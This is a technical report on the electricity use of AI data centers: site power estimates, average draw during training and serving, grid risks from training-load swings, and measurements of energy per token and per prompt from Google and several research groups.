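Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports 121 air-cooled chillers in images of the site from September 2025 and estimates that they could support about 200 MW. This estimate can be checked against the owner's stock market filing, which describes the first group of chips as about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes that phrase to mean the power of the servers alone, and adds 14 percent for other computing equipment to reach 239 MW of IT power. The chiller estimate was therefore about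 16 percent too low, or 5 percent too low if the company's figure already included all the computing equipment.

Over the following months, large arrays of fans appeared beside the buildings. Epoch AI identified them as dry coolers, which release heat without evaporating water. By June 2026, it had three estimates of the site's IT power:

| Evidence | IT power |
|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | about 850 MW |
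| Gas turbines that supply the site | about 900 MW |
| Chips and power in the company's filing | 946 MW |

Epoch AI used the highest figure because it trusts chip counts more than cooling estimates. The other two figures are close enough that the filing is unlikely to describe chips the site couldn't yet run.

One weakness of the cooling method is that a cooler's capacity depends on the water and air temperatures. A dry cooler releases heat roughly in proportion to the difference between the two. With water at 45 °C, it can remove about twice as much heat when the air is 25 °C as when it is 35 °C. An analyst who doesn't know the water temperature can therefore misjudge the site's power even after counting every fan correctly.

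Satellite images also can't show whether the fans are running, so Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a site has started operating. Its forecast of about 1.5 GW at Colossus 2 in early 2027 is even less certain, because the coolers it expects by then would support only about 1.39 GW, and it assumes that mobile units could make up the difference.

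## How close to full power do training and serving run?

The computers at an AI site draw less power on average than the site can supply. During a large training run, the chips probably average 60 to 90 percent of their rated power. Servers that answer users probably average between a third and a little over half of theirs, unless the operator gives them other work in quiet hours. Measurements of whole sites are scarce because large cloud companies rarely disclose them, as Vercellino, Willard and colleagues point out in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026).

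### Why sites have more capacity than they use

A server's rated power is roughly the sum of the maximums of all its parts, but the parts seldom peak together. Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements of an H100 server that peaked at 8.4 kW in training, 18 percent below its rating of 10.2 kW. In planning Meta's 150 MW cluster, Ardestani and colleagues allotted each rack about 10 percent less power than its parts might need at their busiest.

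Owners also deliberately keep chips below their maximum power. In simulations for Meta's cluster, limiting each GPU to 1,000 W instead of 1,200 W cut its power by 17 percent but its performance by only 5 percent. Meta could use the saved power for more GPUs and get about 9 percent more computing from the same site. It first set the limit at 960 W, then raised it to 1,020 W after measurements showed that the racks had spare power capacity. At that limit, multiplying the number of GPUs by their 1,200 W rating would overstate their maximum draw by 18 percent.

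Some capacity goes unused because the racks don't divide it evenly. Electricity reaches Meta's racks through switchboards of about 3 MW each. The average switchboard has about 160 kW left over, but 13 percent have less than 50 kW. GPUs in a synchronous run have to keep the same pace, so the switchboard with the least spare power limits them all. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that this imbalance leaves 5 to 10 percent of the power unused.

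Data centers leave even more of their grid connection capacity unused. Smith and colleagues estimate that they use only about half of it, because operators want redundancy and room for maintenance.

### How training power rises and falls

In a synchronous training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. A GPU draws close to its rated power while it calculates and can fall close to idle power during the exchange. In most data centers, such changes would average out because thousands of machines are doing unrelated work. In a training run, all the chips change at nearly the same moment, so the whole site's power rises and falls with them.

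Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published power readings from a large training job on H100 servers in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025). They found that most of the variation had frequencies between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. They write that power swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts in the largest jobs.

The size of the swing follows from the chips' power. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes that an H100 draws 700 W at full load and about 100 W when idle, and that power supplies lose 10 percent. The difference at the grid is then

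(700 − 100) ÷ 0.9 = 667 W per GPU,

or about 67 MW for 100,000 GPUs.

Power also drops when the chips pause to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which the run can resume. If a failure stops the run, the chips' power use suddenly falls by more than half, and it rises just as suddenly when they restart.

### Why the swings worry grid operators

Power plants can't follow such fast changes. According to Nvidia, generators can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

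Repeated power swings can also cause resonance. Parts of a power system oscillate at natural frequencies, and a load that varies at one of them can make the oscillation grow. Long transmission lines between regions tend to oscillate below 1 cycle per second, and neighboring power plants at about 1 to 2.5. A training step of one to ten seconds repeats at 0.1 to 1 cycle per second, which is in the range of the oscillations between regions.

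The shafts of large turbines have higher natural frequencies, starting at about 7 cycles per second. Siemens Energy's *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025) warns that training loads could damage nearby generators. The company sells equipment to steady such loads, so it has a commercial interest in the warning.

Choukse and colleagues compare the danger to a January 2019 incident in which an unstable generating unit in Florida set off an oscillation that stopped only after the unit went out of service. The unit's power varied by about 200 MW, and the oscillation caused no serious disruption. By the H100 calculation, a single training run on about 300,000 GPUs could produce a swing of that size.

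Data centers can also destabilize the grid by disconnecting from it, whatever their computers are doing. After a fault on a transmission line in Virginia in 2024, 1.5 GW of data center load disconnected within 82 seconds. On July 22, 2026, nearly 3.9 GW of data center load switched to on-site generators after a routine disturbance, according to PJM (2026), the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. It was the largest such event in PJM's history.

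The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, has responded to both problems. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that large customers' loads had dropped or oscillated within seconds, leaving little or no time to react. In May 2026, NERC issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, that recommends seven actions for grid companies. These include finding out how fast a data center's power use can change and whether it will do training or inference, and reviewing their studies when an owner converts a site to AI training.

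The alert was not binding, but in July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to prepare mandatory standards (Patel, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

### Ways to smooth the swings

One remedy is to give GPUs filler work while they exchange results. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that monitors each GPU and starts unneeded matrix multiplications when the GPU's activity falls. Firefly could raise a GPU's draw to its full rated power and slowed training by less than 5 percent. But it needed many processor cores to read the GPUs' activity every millisecond, and a crash in the filler work could stop the training job.

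Meta's monitoring was too slow to start filler work at the right moment, so Ardestani and colleagues wrote a filler program that runs all the time. When its instructions take longer than usual, a sign that training needs the same part of the chip, the program stops using that part. The filler can draw nearly 800 W per GPU. In a large training cluster, it removed the pulses completely and slowed training by less than 3 percent.

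Nvidia built another remedy into the GB200. An operator can set how quickly a GPU's power may rise and fall, its minimum power during a run, and how long it stays at that minimum after work stops. Choukse and colleagues simulated the highest minimum, 90 percent of rated power, on their recorded readings and found that it raised energy use by 10.5 percent. The chips in a run the size of Grok 4's on H100s would use up to 278 GWh, so the same percentage increase would be up to about 29 GWh.

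Even then, a GB200 GPU's draw can vary by 20 percent of its rated power, because it can briefly exceed that rating by 10 percent. That would be too much for a utility that allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW.

Energy storage in the racks avoids most of this waste. It charges while the GPUs exchange results and discharges while they calculate, which also lowers the site's peak. Storage large enough to cover the start and end of a run would be expensive, so Choukse and colleagues recommend storage for the regular pulses, and filler work or GPU settings for starts and stops.

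Filler work and power floors bring a site's power draw closer to its capacity without adding useful computing, so a site drawing close to full power is not necessarily using its chips well.

### The daily cycle of serving

Chips used for serving don't all work in step, because each copy of a model answers its own users. Total demand follows users' daily routines. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes a simulation of 240 servers with a realistic pattern of requests based on records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Power peaked in the afternoon and fell toward the idle level overnight. The peak was only 19 percent above the daily average, partly because idle servers still draw power.

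Operators have to size a service for its busiest hour and add spare servers in case some fail. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) adds 8 percent to the energy per request for uneven demand over the day and 10 percent for spare capacity. Both figures are illustrative assumptions, not measurements from a particular company.

Because servers are busy at different moments, an operator can also install more of them than the power supply could support if all ran at full load. In a study summarized by Vercellino and colleagues, Pratyush Patel and colleagues found that training peaks came within about 3 percent of the power limit, while inference left about 21 percent unused. Patel and colleagues designed a system that slows servers in the rare cases when too many are busy at once, and estimated that it could let an operator run about 30 percent more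 inference servers on the same power supply.

*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reports that DeepSeek ran its two main models for users on 278 eight-GPU servers at the peak of one day in February 2025 and on 226.75 on average, or 82 percent of the peak. At night, DeepSeek moved servers from answering users to research and training.

The difference between the peak and average number of servers in use is about 51, equivalent to about 9,800 GPU-hours a day. Ten days of that would nearly match the 100,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

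Operators can also fill quiet hours with batch jobs, such as processing a large collection of documents for a customer who can wait until morning. They can serve requests from other time zones too, since the distance adds little delay.

### Average draw and a year's energy

Over a year, the average power of a server depends on how much of its capacity is in use and how much power it draws when idle. Smith and colleagues calculate it as

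average power = power at full load × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization),

where utilization is the average share of the server's maximum computing in use. They assume 80 percent for training servers and, by 2030, 20 percent for inference servers. They set idle power at 20 percent of the rating, although some industry experts told them that it could reach 50 percent where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly.

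If a busy server draws 82 percent of its rating, as the H100 server did, training servers average 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or about 70 percent of their rating. Inference servers average about 32 percent, or 56 percent if idle power is at the experts' 50 percent.

Estimates based on the training step itself are similar or higher. Calculation takes 55 to 80 percent of each step, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). An H100 that draws 700 W while calculating and 100 W otherwise would therefore average 61 to 83 percent of its rating. With the simulated power floor, the chips would have averaged 90 to 100 percent of their rating. Without it, they averaged 81 to 90 percent if the 10.5 percent increase refers to the chips alone.

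| Work | Average draw | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training, during a run | 61 to 83% of the chips' rating | Share of each step spent calculating |
| Training, during a run | 81 to 90% of the chips' rating | Inferred from Choukse and colleagues' readings |
| Training, over a year | 70% of the servers' rating | Assumptions of Smith and colleagues |
| Serving, over a day | about 35% of a row's capacity | Simulation with a realistic pattern of requests |
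| Serving, over a year | 32 to 56% of the servers' rating | Assumptions of Smith and colleagues |

The simulated figure comes from a row of 23 racks that drew about 250 kW at its peak, out of roughly 600 kW of capacity. The calculation assumes that the row's peak was also 19 percent above its average.

The estimates for serving are the weakest, because Smith and colleagues found no data to confirm how busy inference servers typically are. Raising both the idle power and the utilization they assume for inference servers from 20 to 30 percent adds about 20 percent to their forecast of all American data centers' electricity use in 2030. *From Chips to Grids* (Nowicka, 2026) puts typical utilization at 30 to 40 percent for clusters that many customers share. DeepSeek's 82 percent is compatible with these lower figures because it counts servers assigned to the service, some of which may have been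 partly idle.

For a whole site, the difference between a high and a low assumption is large. Epoch AI lists the New Carlisle site at 1,037 MW of IT power capacity. With the average annual PUE of 1.145 that Smith and colleagues estimate for AI facilities, its yearly energy would be

1,037 MW × average share × 8,760 hours × 1.145.

- At 80 percent, near the top of the estimates for training, the site would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 950 MW.
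- At 32 percent, the low estimate for serving, it would use about 3.3 terawatt-hours, an average of 380 MW.

San Diego's average draw of about 800 MW is between the low and high cases. The true figure is probably closer to the high case, since Epoch AI's typical range of 60 to 80 percent gives 6.2 to 8.3 terawatt-hours. The low case would require a site that mostly served users and left its servers idle in quiet hours. Even for such a site it is slightly too low, because the power used by cooling and lost in conversion doesn't fall in proportion when the computers are idle.

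## What sets the energy used per token?

Two sites that draw the same power can produce very different amounts of text, because the energy used per token varies widely:

energy per token = power ÷ tokens per second.

A joule is one watt for one second, and a watt-hour is 3,600 joules. A chip that draws 300 W while it writes 100 tokens a second therefore uses 3 joules per token. How an operator runs a model can affect the energy per token more than the choice of model does. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one model on one H100 and measured 4.7 joules per token with one request at a time and 0.1 joules with 64 at once.

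### What the chip does during a request

During prefill, the first stage, the whole prompt is already available, so the chip can process all its tokens in parallel. The speed of the chip's arithmetic usually limits how fast prefill runs. For every token, the chip also stores intermediate results that the model uses to process later tokens. These stored results are called the key-value cache, or KV cache.

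In decode, the chip generates a request's tokens one at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. At each step, it reads the model's weights and the cache from memory, then does a small amount of arithmetic to produce one token. When it serves few requests at once, it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3 32B has about 32 billion weights, which take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so reading all the weights once, as it must for each token, takes about 19 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes roughly two operations per weight, or 64 billion in all, which the chip could do in 0.06 milliseconds at its peak speed on 16-bit numbers. A lone request would therefore leave the arithmetic units idle more than 99 percent of the time, and it couldn't receive more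 than about 52 tokens a second.

A chip draws power even when idle. Verma's H100 drew about 69 W at idle, a tenth of its rated power, and reading weights from memory takes considerably more. When the chip serves only one request, all the energy used in each step goes into a single token.

### Sharing the cost among users

Batching spreads the energy used to read the weights over many tokens. The chip reads the weights once per step and uses them to generate the next token of every answer in the batch, so a batch of 64 requests yields 64 tokens per pass instead of one. Modern serving software uses continuous batching, which replaces each finished request with a new one to keep the batch full as long as requests keep arriving.

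Verma ran models on an H100 GPU with a set of school math problems and measured the GPU's energy per output token at three batch sizes. All the models used 16-bit numbers except the last, whose weights were compressed to 4 bits.

| Model | 1 request | 16 requests | 64 requests | Power with 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.03 J | 0.29 J | 0.091 J | 288 W |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.70 J | 0.32 J | 0.10 J | 259 W |
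| Qwen3 30B, mixture of experts | 6.67 J | 0.66 J | 0.21 J | 263 W |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.85 J | 0.88 J | 0.30 J | 446 W |
| Qwen3 32B, 4-bit weights | 8.16 J | 0.60 J | 0.227 J | 357 W |

Verma reports that processing 64 requests at once instead of one cuts the energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47. That range fits the three conventional 16-bit models, but the factor was 32 for the mixture-of-experts model and 36 for the 4-bit model. The factor would be 64 if the chip produced 64 times as many tokens per second at the same power, but a chip handling more requests draws more power and takes longer over each step.

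Dividing power by energy per token gives the speed. Qwen3 8B used 259 W and 0.10 joules per token, so the H100 generated about 2,600 tokens a second, or 40 for each request. The chip was drawing little more than a third of its rated 700 W, so a larger batch would probably have lowered the energy per token further.

### A ten-token answer and a 512-token answer

Longer answers can lower the energy used per token while raising the energy used per request. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with about a billion weights, on an H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. They sent requests in batches of 16, each with a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. Lengthening the answers from 10 to 512 tokens cut the GPU's energy use per output token from 7.46 to 0.72 joules but raised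 it per request from about 74 to 371 joules.

Their explanation is that a batch has a fixed cost, mostly prefill, and a further cost for every step of decode:

batch energy = fixed energy + number of steps × energy per step.

The two measurements let us solve for both terms. The extra 502 steps added 4,740 joules, or about 9.4 joules per step. Each step produces one token for each of the 16 requests, so that is 0.59 joules per token. In the short case, the ten steps used 94 of the 1,190 joules, which leaves a fixed energy use of about 1,100 joules.

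The fixed energy was 92 percent of the total with 10-token answers but 18 percent with 512-token answers, because it was spread over 8,192 output tokens instead of 160. By this formula, the energy per token falls toward a minimum of 0.59 joules as answers get longer. Vellaisamy and colleagues caution that each step takes more energy in very long answers because the chip has a larger cache to read.

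The 16 prompts contained about 65,000 tokens, so by the same figures prefill used at most 0.017 joules per token, about 1/35 of the energy for writing one. Reading a prompt about 35 times as long as the answer would therefore use as much energy as writing the answer. Chatbot prompts are seldom that long relative to the answer, but software agents often reread a long record of their work before writing a few lines.

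Long prompts also reduce the benefit of batching. With 10-token answers, a single request used 6.31 times as much energy per token as a batch of 16 when prompts were 512 tokens long, but only 1.17 times as much when they were about 4,000 tokens long. One long prompt already keeps the arithmetic units busy, so each added request takes almost as much energy as it would alone.

### Why the measurements differ

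Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 models on H100s and the newer Blackwell-generation B200. Larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5, compared with 43 to 47 in Verma's results. Most of the gap comes from the starting point. Verma started from a single request, while Chung and colleagues studied busy servers, and the smallest batches in their comparison of number formats already held 8 requests. In Verma's results, going from 1 to 16 requests cut energy per token by a factor of 10 to 15, and going from 16 to 64 cut it by a further factor of only about 3.

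The researchers also counted energy differently. Vellaisamy and colleagues counted all the energy used from the start of the prompt to the last token. Chung and colleagues measured only the steady period when the batch was full. For *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Yang and Armour kept a queue of requests waiting to keep the chips constantly busy, and discarded the first 10 percent and last 15 percent of each run. They tested 86 sets of downloadable weights on hardware ranging from a desktop GPU to a server with eight H100s, using benchmark questions in mathematics, science, coding and other subjects.

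| Model and chips | Load | Joules per output token | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, one H200 | 16 requests, long prompts, 10-token answers | 7.46 | Vellaisamy and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B, one H200 | 16 requests, long prompts, 512-token answers | 0.72 | Vellaisamy and colleagues |
| Qwen3 32B, one H100 | 1 request, math problems | 12.85 | Verma |
| Qwen3 32B, one H100 | 64 requests, math problems | 0.30 | Verma |
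| Qwen3 32B, one B200 | 128 requests, hard problems with reasoning | 0.31 | Chung and colleagues |
| Qwen3 32B, one B200 | 512 requests, ordinary chat | 0.15 | Chung and colleagues |
| Qwen3 235B, eight H100s | Full batches, benchmark questions | about 3 | Yang and Armour |

The figures for energy per token for Qwen3 32B alone differ by a factor of 85. In one test, a model with a billion weights used more energy per token than a model with 32 billion did in three others. Joules per token is of little use without the load, and the number of tokens isn't a reliable guide to total energy either. Yang and Armour found that ranking models by the number of tokens they generated put 18 to 24 percent of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E2B generated nearly the same number of tokens on the same desktop GPU, but their energy use differed 23-fold.

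All these laboratory measurements cover only the GPUs. At a site full of GB200 racks, GPUs account for about 40 percent of the power capacity, so the whole data center uses considerably more energy per token than was measured.

### What reasoning adds

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and every token of it uses energy whether or not the user sees it. Chung and colleagues tested Qwen3 32B, which can work with or without reasoning. An ordinary chat reply averaged 627 tokens and used 95 joules, while a hard problem with reasoning took 7,035 tokens and 2,192 joules, or about 0.6 watt-hours. The second response was about 11 times as long and used about twice as much energy per token, so it used about 23 times as much energy in total.

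Yang and Armour put the same questions to the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Across 44 such pairs, reasoning increased energy use about 3.7 times on average. This is a better estimate of the energy a user adds by turning reasoning on than the 23-fold difference, which also includes the change from casual conversation to difficult problems.

Using more energy didn't always produce better answers. IBM's Granite 4.2 30B with reasoning used 27 times as much energy as Gemma 4 26B without it, on the same chip, and scored slightly lower (77.6 against 79.5). Reasoning models achieved the highest scores on every size of hardware, but in each case a model without reasoning came within five points of the best score using a quarter to a sixth of the energy.

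### Memory and long contexts

Larger batches use less energy per token, but the chip's memory is one limit on batch size. It has to hold the model's weights and a separate cache for each request in progress, and each cache grows with every token the model reads or writes for that request.

For Qwen3 32B, the model's published design implies about 0.26 megabytes of cache per token at 16-bit precision. An answer that will reach 7,000 tokens is on average half written, so its cache averages about 0.9 gigabytes. A B200 has 180 to 192 gigabytes of memory, and the weights take 64 of them, which leaves room for somewhat more than 100 such answers at once. Chung and colleagues measured a maximum batch of 128 for reasoning problems, compared with 512 for chat, where the answers were much shorter.

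The smaller batch explains only part of the twofold difference in energy per token. With both tasks limited to 128 requests, the reasoning tokens still took 1.5 times as much energy (0.312 against 0.209 joules), because the chip had more cache to read at every step. Yang and Armour found that tokens late in long answers took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as other tokens. In a test with a fixed list of questions, the short answers finish first, and the last long ones may run in a nearly empty batch on a chip that still draws a lot of power.

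Adding chips can reduce the energy used per token when memory limits the batch size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B left so little free memory on one H100 that the batch couldn't exceed 64 requests. On two H100s the batch could reach 2,048, and at that size the pair used less energy per token than the single chip. Memory also limited DeepSeek R1 on eight B200s, which was still becoming more efficient at the largest batch that fit. A smaller coding model, Qwen3 Coder 30B, stopped becoming more efficient at about 512 requests because by then it was using most of the chip's computing capacity.

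Developers also shrink the cache itself. *DeepSeek-V2* introduced a compressed cache, and *Position* (2026), which proposes judging inference by tokens per joule, reports that DeepSeek-V4 needs about a tenth of the cache of V3.2. *Position* also collects energy figures for models with around 65 billion weights on H100s. A conventional model used about 3.5 joules per token in batches of 8, and one with a compressed cache used about 1.1 in batches of 24. These figures come from different studies with different software, so they only roughly indicate the saving.

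The energy used per token depends heavily on the length of the requests. Epoch AI modeled how many tokens the world's AI chips installed at the end of 2025 could generate with a model like Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It estimated between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on request length. Dividing the roughly 30 GW that those chips needed by this output gives 1.5 to 60 joules per token for whole data centers. This is a crude estimate because the 30 GW is capacity and includes chips that weren't yet running, but the range is wide enough that a single average would mean little.

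### The price of a fast reply

The other limit is how long users will wait. Each decode step takes longer when the chip handles more requests, so every user's answer appears more slowly. Running Qwen3 32B with 64 requests at once, Verma's H100 generated about 1,500 tokens a second, or 23 per user. A single user could have received up to 52 tokens a second, but at more than 40 times the energy per token.

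An operator therefore chooses a speed and then uses the largest batch that reaches it. A reply at 23 tokens a second is faster than most people read, but an agent that writes thousands of tokens before its next action may keep its user waiting for minutes. Overnight jobs need no particular speed, so they can keep batches large when fewer users are online, which holds down the energy per token.

When tokens must arrive quickly, an older chip can use less energy per token than a newer one. Chung and colleagues served a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model and required a token at least every 50 milliseconds. Within that limit, one B200 could serve 64 requests at a time, while two of the older H100s, splitting the arithmetic, could serve 128 and used less energy per token.

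Prefill can also delay decode. When a chip stops to process a 100,000-token prompt, the other users in its batch have to wait for their next token. Some serving software splits long prompts into chunks and processes them between decode steps. Other systems run the two phases on separate chips, so each group of chips can use the batch size that suits its phase.

### Cheaper tokens from the same chip

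Because decode spends so much of its time on memory, many ways to save energy involve fetching less data for each token.

**Mixture-of-experts models** can use less energy per token because they fetch only some of their weights for each one. Qwen3 30B has about 30 billion weights but uses around 3 billion per token. Chung and colleagues found that it used 3.56 times less energy per token than the conventional Qwen3 32B, with each model at its most efficient setting on B200s. Verma measured a smaller saving on an H100, 1.9 times for one request and 1.4 times for a batch of 64. The saving probably shrinks in larger batches because requests often need different parts of the model, so fewer of them share each fetched weight. All the weights must also fit in memory. Qwen3 235B uses 22 billion weights per token, fewer than the 32B model, but it needs more GPUs to hold the rest, so it used more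 energy.

**Lower precision** means each weight takes fewer bytes to fetch and leaves more memory for caches. Yang and Armour found that 8-bit versions of models used about a quarter less energy than 16-bit ones, with no measurable change in their overall scores. Chung and colleagues found that the effect depended on batch size. With 8 to 16 requests, the 8-bit versions used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30 percent. With 65 to 256 requests, they used less in 11 of 12, by a median of 11 percent. Converting numbers between formats takes extra work, and the chip makes up for it only when it has enough requests to use its faster 8-bit arithmetic.

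Going down to 4 bits saves more energy but can make a model less accurate. In Verma's tests, compressing the weights of Qwen3 32B cut energy per token by 36 percent for a single request and by 24 percent for 64 requests. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B solved 85.8 percent of a set of math problems at 16 bits and 82.0 percent at 4 bits. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.3 percentage points, so an operator who checked that test alone could miss most of the lost accuracy.

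**Speculative decoding** gets several tokens from one pass through the weights. A small, fast program guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which takes about as long as writing one token. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first mistake and corrects that token. The method doesn't change the quality of the output if it is done properly.

Verma tested EAGLE3, a trained guessing model, with two Qwen3 models. It increased tokens per second by 13 to 30 percent for batches of 4 to 64 requests. At the same power, that would cut energy per token by 12 to 23 percent, but the real saving may be smaller because guessing and checking add arithmetic, which can raise power. A simpler method that guesses by copying earlier phrases from the text increased speed by 30 percent with 4 requests and barely at all with 64. With a single request, it was less than half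 as fast as ordinary decoding because short math problems contain few phrases to copy.

**Prompt caching** avoids repeating prefill. When a user sends a second message, the model needs the entire conversation again, but the operator can reuse the earlier KV cache instead of rebuilding it. In the test of Llama 3.2 1B, removing the fixed energy use would have saved up to 92 percent of the energy for 10-token answers but only 18 percent for 512-token ones. DeepSeek reported that on one day in 2025, its service had already stored the results for 56 percent of input tokens.

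Agents benefit most from caching, since each of their steps repeats nearly all the text of the step before. But the cache for so much text is hard to store. SemiAnalysis describes systems that move parts of the cache from the GPUs to ordinary memory or disks, and that send each conversation back to the machine that holds its cache. Benchmarks that use isolated requests of a fixed length don't measure the savings from caching or the overhead of moving the data.

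These gains don't simply multiply. For example, lower precision and speculative decoding both reduce the time spent waiting for memory, so using one leaves less to gain from the other.

### Newer chips

Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the H100 at the same reply speed and found that the B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 cases. The median saving was 35 percent. New hardware rarely changes how models rank by efficiency, though. Yang and Armour ran the same models on several kinds of GPU, and the ranking stayed almost identical even though energy differed by factors of 0.5 to 2.2.

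The gains are larger for the biggest models and for agents. Nvidia reports that a GB300 rack can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an H200 server when both use the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The result comes from AgentPerf, a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis that requires each agent to receive either 20 or 60 tokens a second. The GB300 can do only about 1.7 times as much raw arithmetic per megawatt as the H100, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H200. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the rack, which lets 72 GPUs run one model together over very fast links and gives them far more memory for long contexts.

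The 20-fold figure is Nvidia's best case, and it doesn't cover all the electricity. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the power figures are measurements of the GPUs and their memory under load. They leave out cooling and the rest of the servers.

Efficiency of this kind matters most where power is scarce. *Position* expresses the output of a site as a ceiling set by its power:

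tokens per second = IT power ÷ energy per token.

A 100 MW site could produce up to 100 million tokens a second at one joule per token, or up to 200 million at half a joule without a new power line. The energy per token here includes all the computing equipment, and the site reaches these limits only if it has enough work and enough chips.

Raw computing power is therefore an increasingly poor measure of how much the world's chips can serve. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power on 8-bit numbers grew 2.6-fold. The first figure uses an index from Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) that accounts for a chip's memory and its communication with other chips as well as its arithmetic. By these figures, a unit of computing power could support about 1.8 times as much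 agent work as a year earlier. Epoch AI attributes the faster growth largely to newer chips and expects it to slow.

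## How much power does serving users add up to?

Answering ordinary chatbot questions takes little power for the number of people it serves. By Google's measurements, a billion typical text prompts a day draw about 10 MW on average, around 1 percent of the capacity of the largest AI sites. Software agents can use hundreds of times as much energy per request, and at that rate a billion agent tasks a day would need gigawatts.

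### What Google measured

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, enough to run a 100-watt television for just under nine seconds. This figure comes from measurements of a working service, while most estimates of the energy per prompt come from laboratory tests or assumptions about hardware.

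The researchers identified every model behind the app, including the supporting ones that sort and route prompts, and the machines assigned to each. They read the machines' power at the power supplies, added up the energy over at least a day, and divided it by the number of prompts. The total has four parts:

| Part | Energy per median prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips while they work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
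| Processors and memory in the host computers | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready for surges and failures | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

The total is 1.72 times the energy of the active chips, well below the factor of 2.44 for a site full of GB200 racks, mainly because Google's buildings are more efficient. With Google's PUE of 1.09 instead of 1.4, the GB200 factor falls to 1.90. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from Google counting the links between chips in the same computer as chip energy and leaving out the data center network, which it considered negligible for a text prompt.

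Google also calculated a narrower figure, 0.10 Wh per prompt, that resembles a laboratory benchmark. It counts only the active chips in the tenth of data centers that used the least energy per prompt. Multiplying it by the number of prompts would miss more than half of the electricity.

Neither figure includes training, data storage, the internet connection or the user's own device. *Is Google's Reveal of Gemini's Impact Progress or Greenwashing?* (2025), a critical review reposted by AI Singapore, cites an assessment of a model from the French developer Mistral in which network traffic caused less than 1 percent of the environmental impact and users' equipment about 3 percent. Leaving out the connection and the device therefore makes little difference.

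### What the median hides

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh is one model's average energy per prompt, not the median across individual prompts. Elsworth and colleagues calculated this average for each model, ranked the models by it, and picked the model that answered the middle prompt in that ranking.

A service's electricity use is the mean energy per prompt multiplied by the number of prompts, and Google published neither. Its researchers reported the median because a few prompts with very long answers, or on underused machines, take a disproportionate share of the energy. The median is a sensible way to describe a typical user's prompt, but it can be far below the mean. Suppose one model answers 60 percent of prompts at 0.24 Wh each and a second answers the other 40 percent at 2 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 0.94 Wh. If the second model used 20 Wh per prompt, the median would still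 be 0.24 Wh.

The method also affects the 33-fold fall in energy per median prompt that Google reported for the year to May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. That would put the median prompt at about 7.9 Wh in May 2024, more than twice a widely quoted estimate of 3 Wh for an early ChatGPT prompt. Part of the improvement probably came from moving most users to smaller models, since the researchers list Google's small Flash models among the reasons for the gains. A user who stayed on a large model may have seen a much smaller saving.

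Google's analysis of the energy used by Gemini prompts doesn't cover image or video generation, according to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025). Outsiders can't check the results because Google didn't release the underlying data. Vahdat and Dean (2025) acknowledge in *How much energy does Google's AI use?* that no independent party had verified the results.

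Mytton's *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* emphasizes that Google metered the energy in production instead of modeling it. Other estimates for text prompts are also close to Google's. The figure is therefore good evidence about an ordinary text prompt in 2025, but weak evidence about the total for Google's AI services.

### Figures from OpenAI and Microsoft

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. He didn't explain what the figure included or what counted as an average query. In Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?*, the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni said a rigorous answer would have to be a range.

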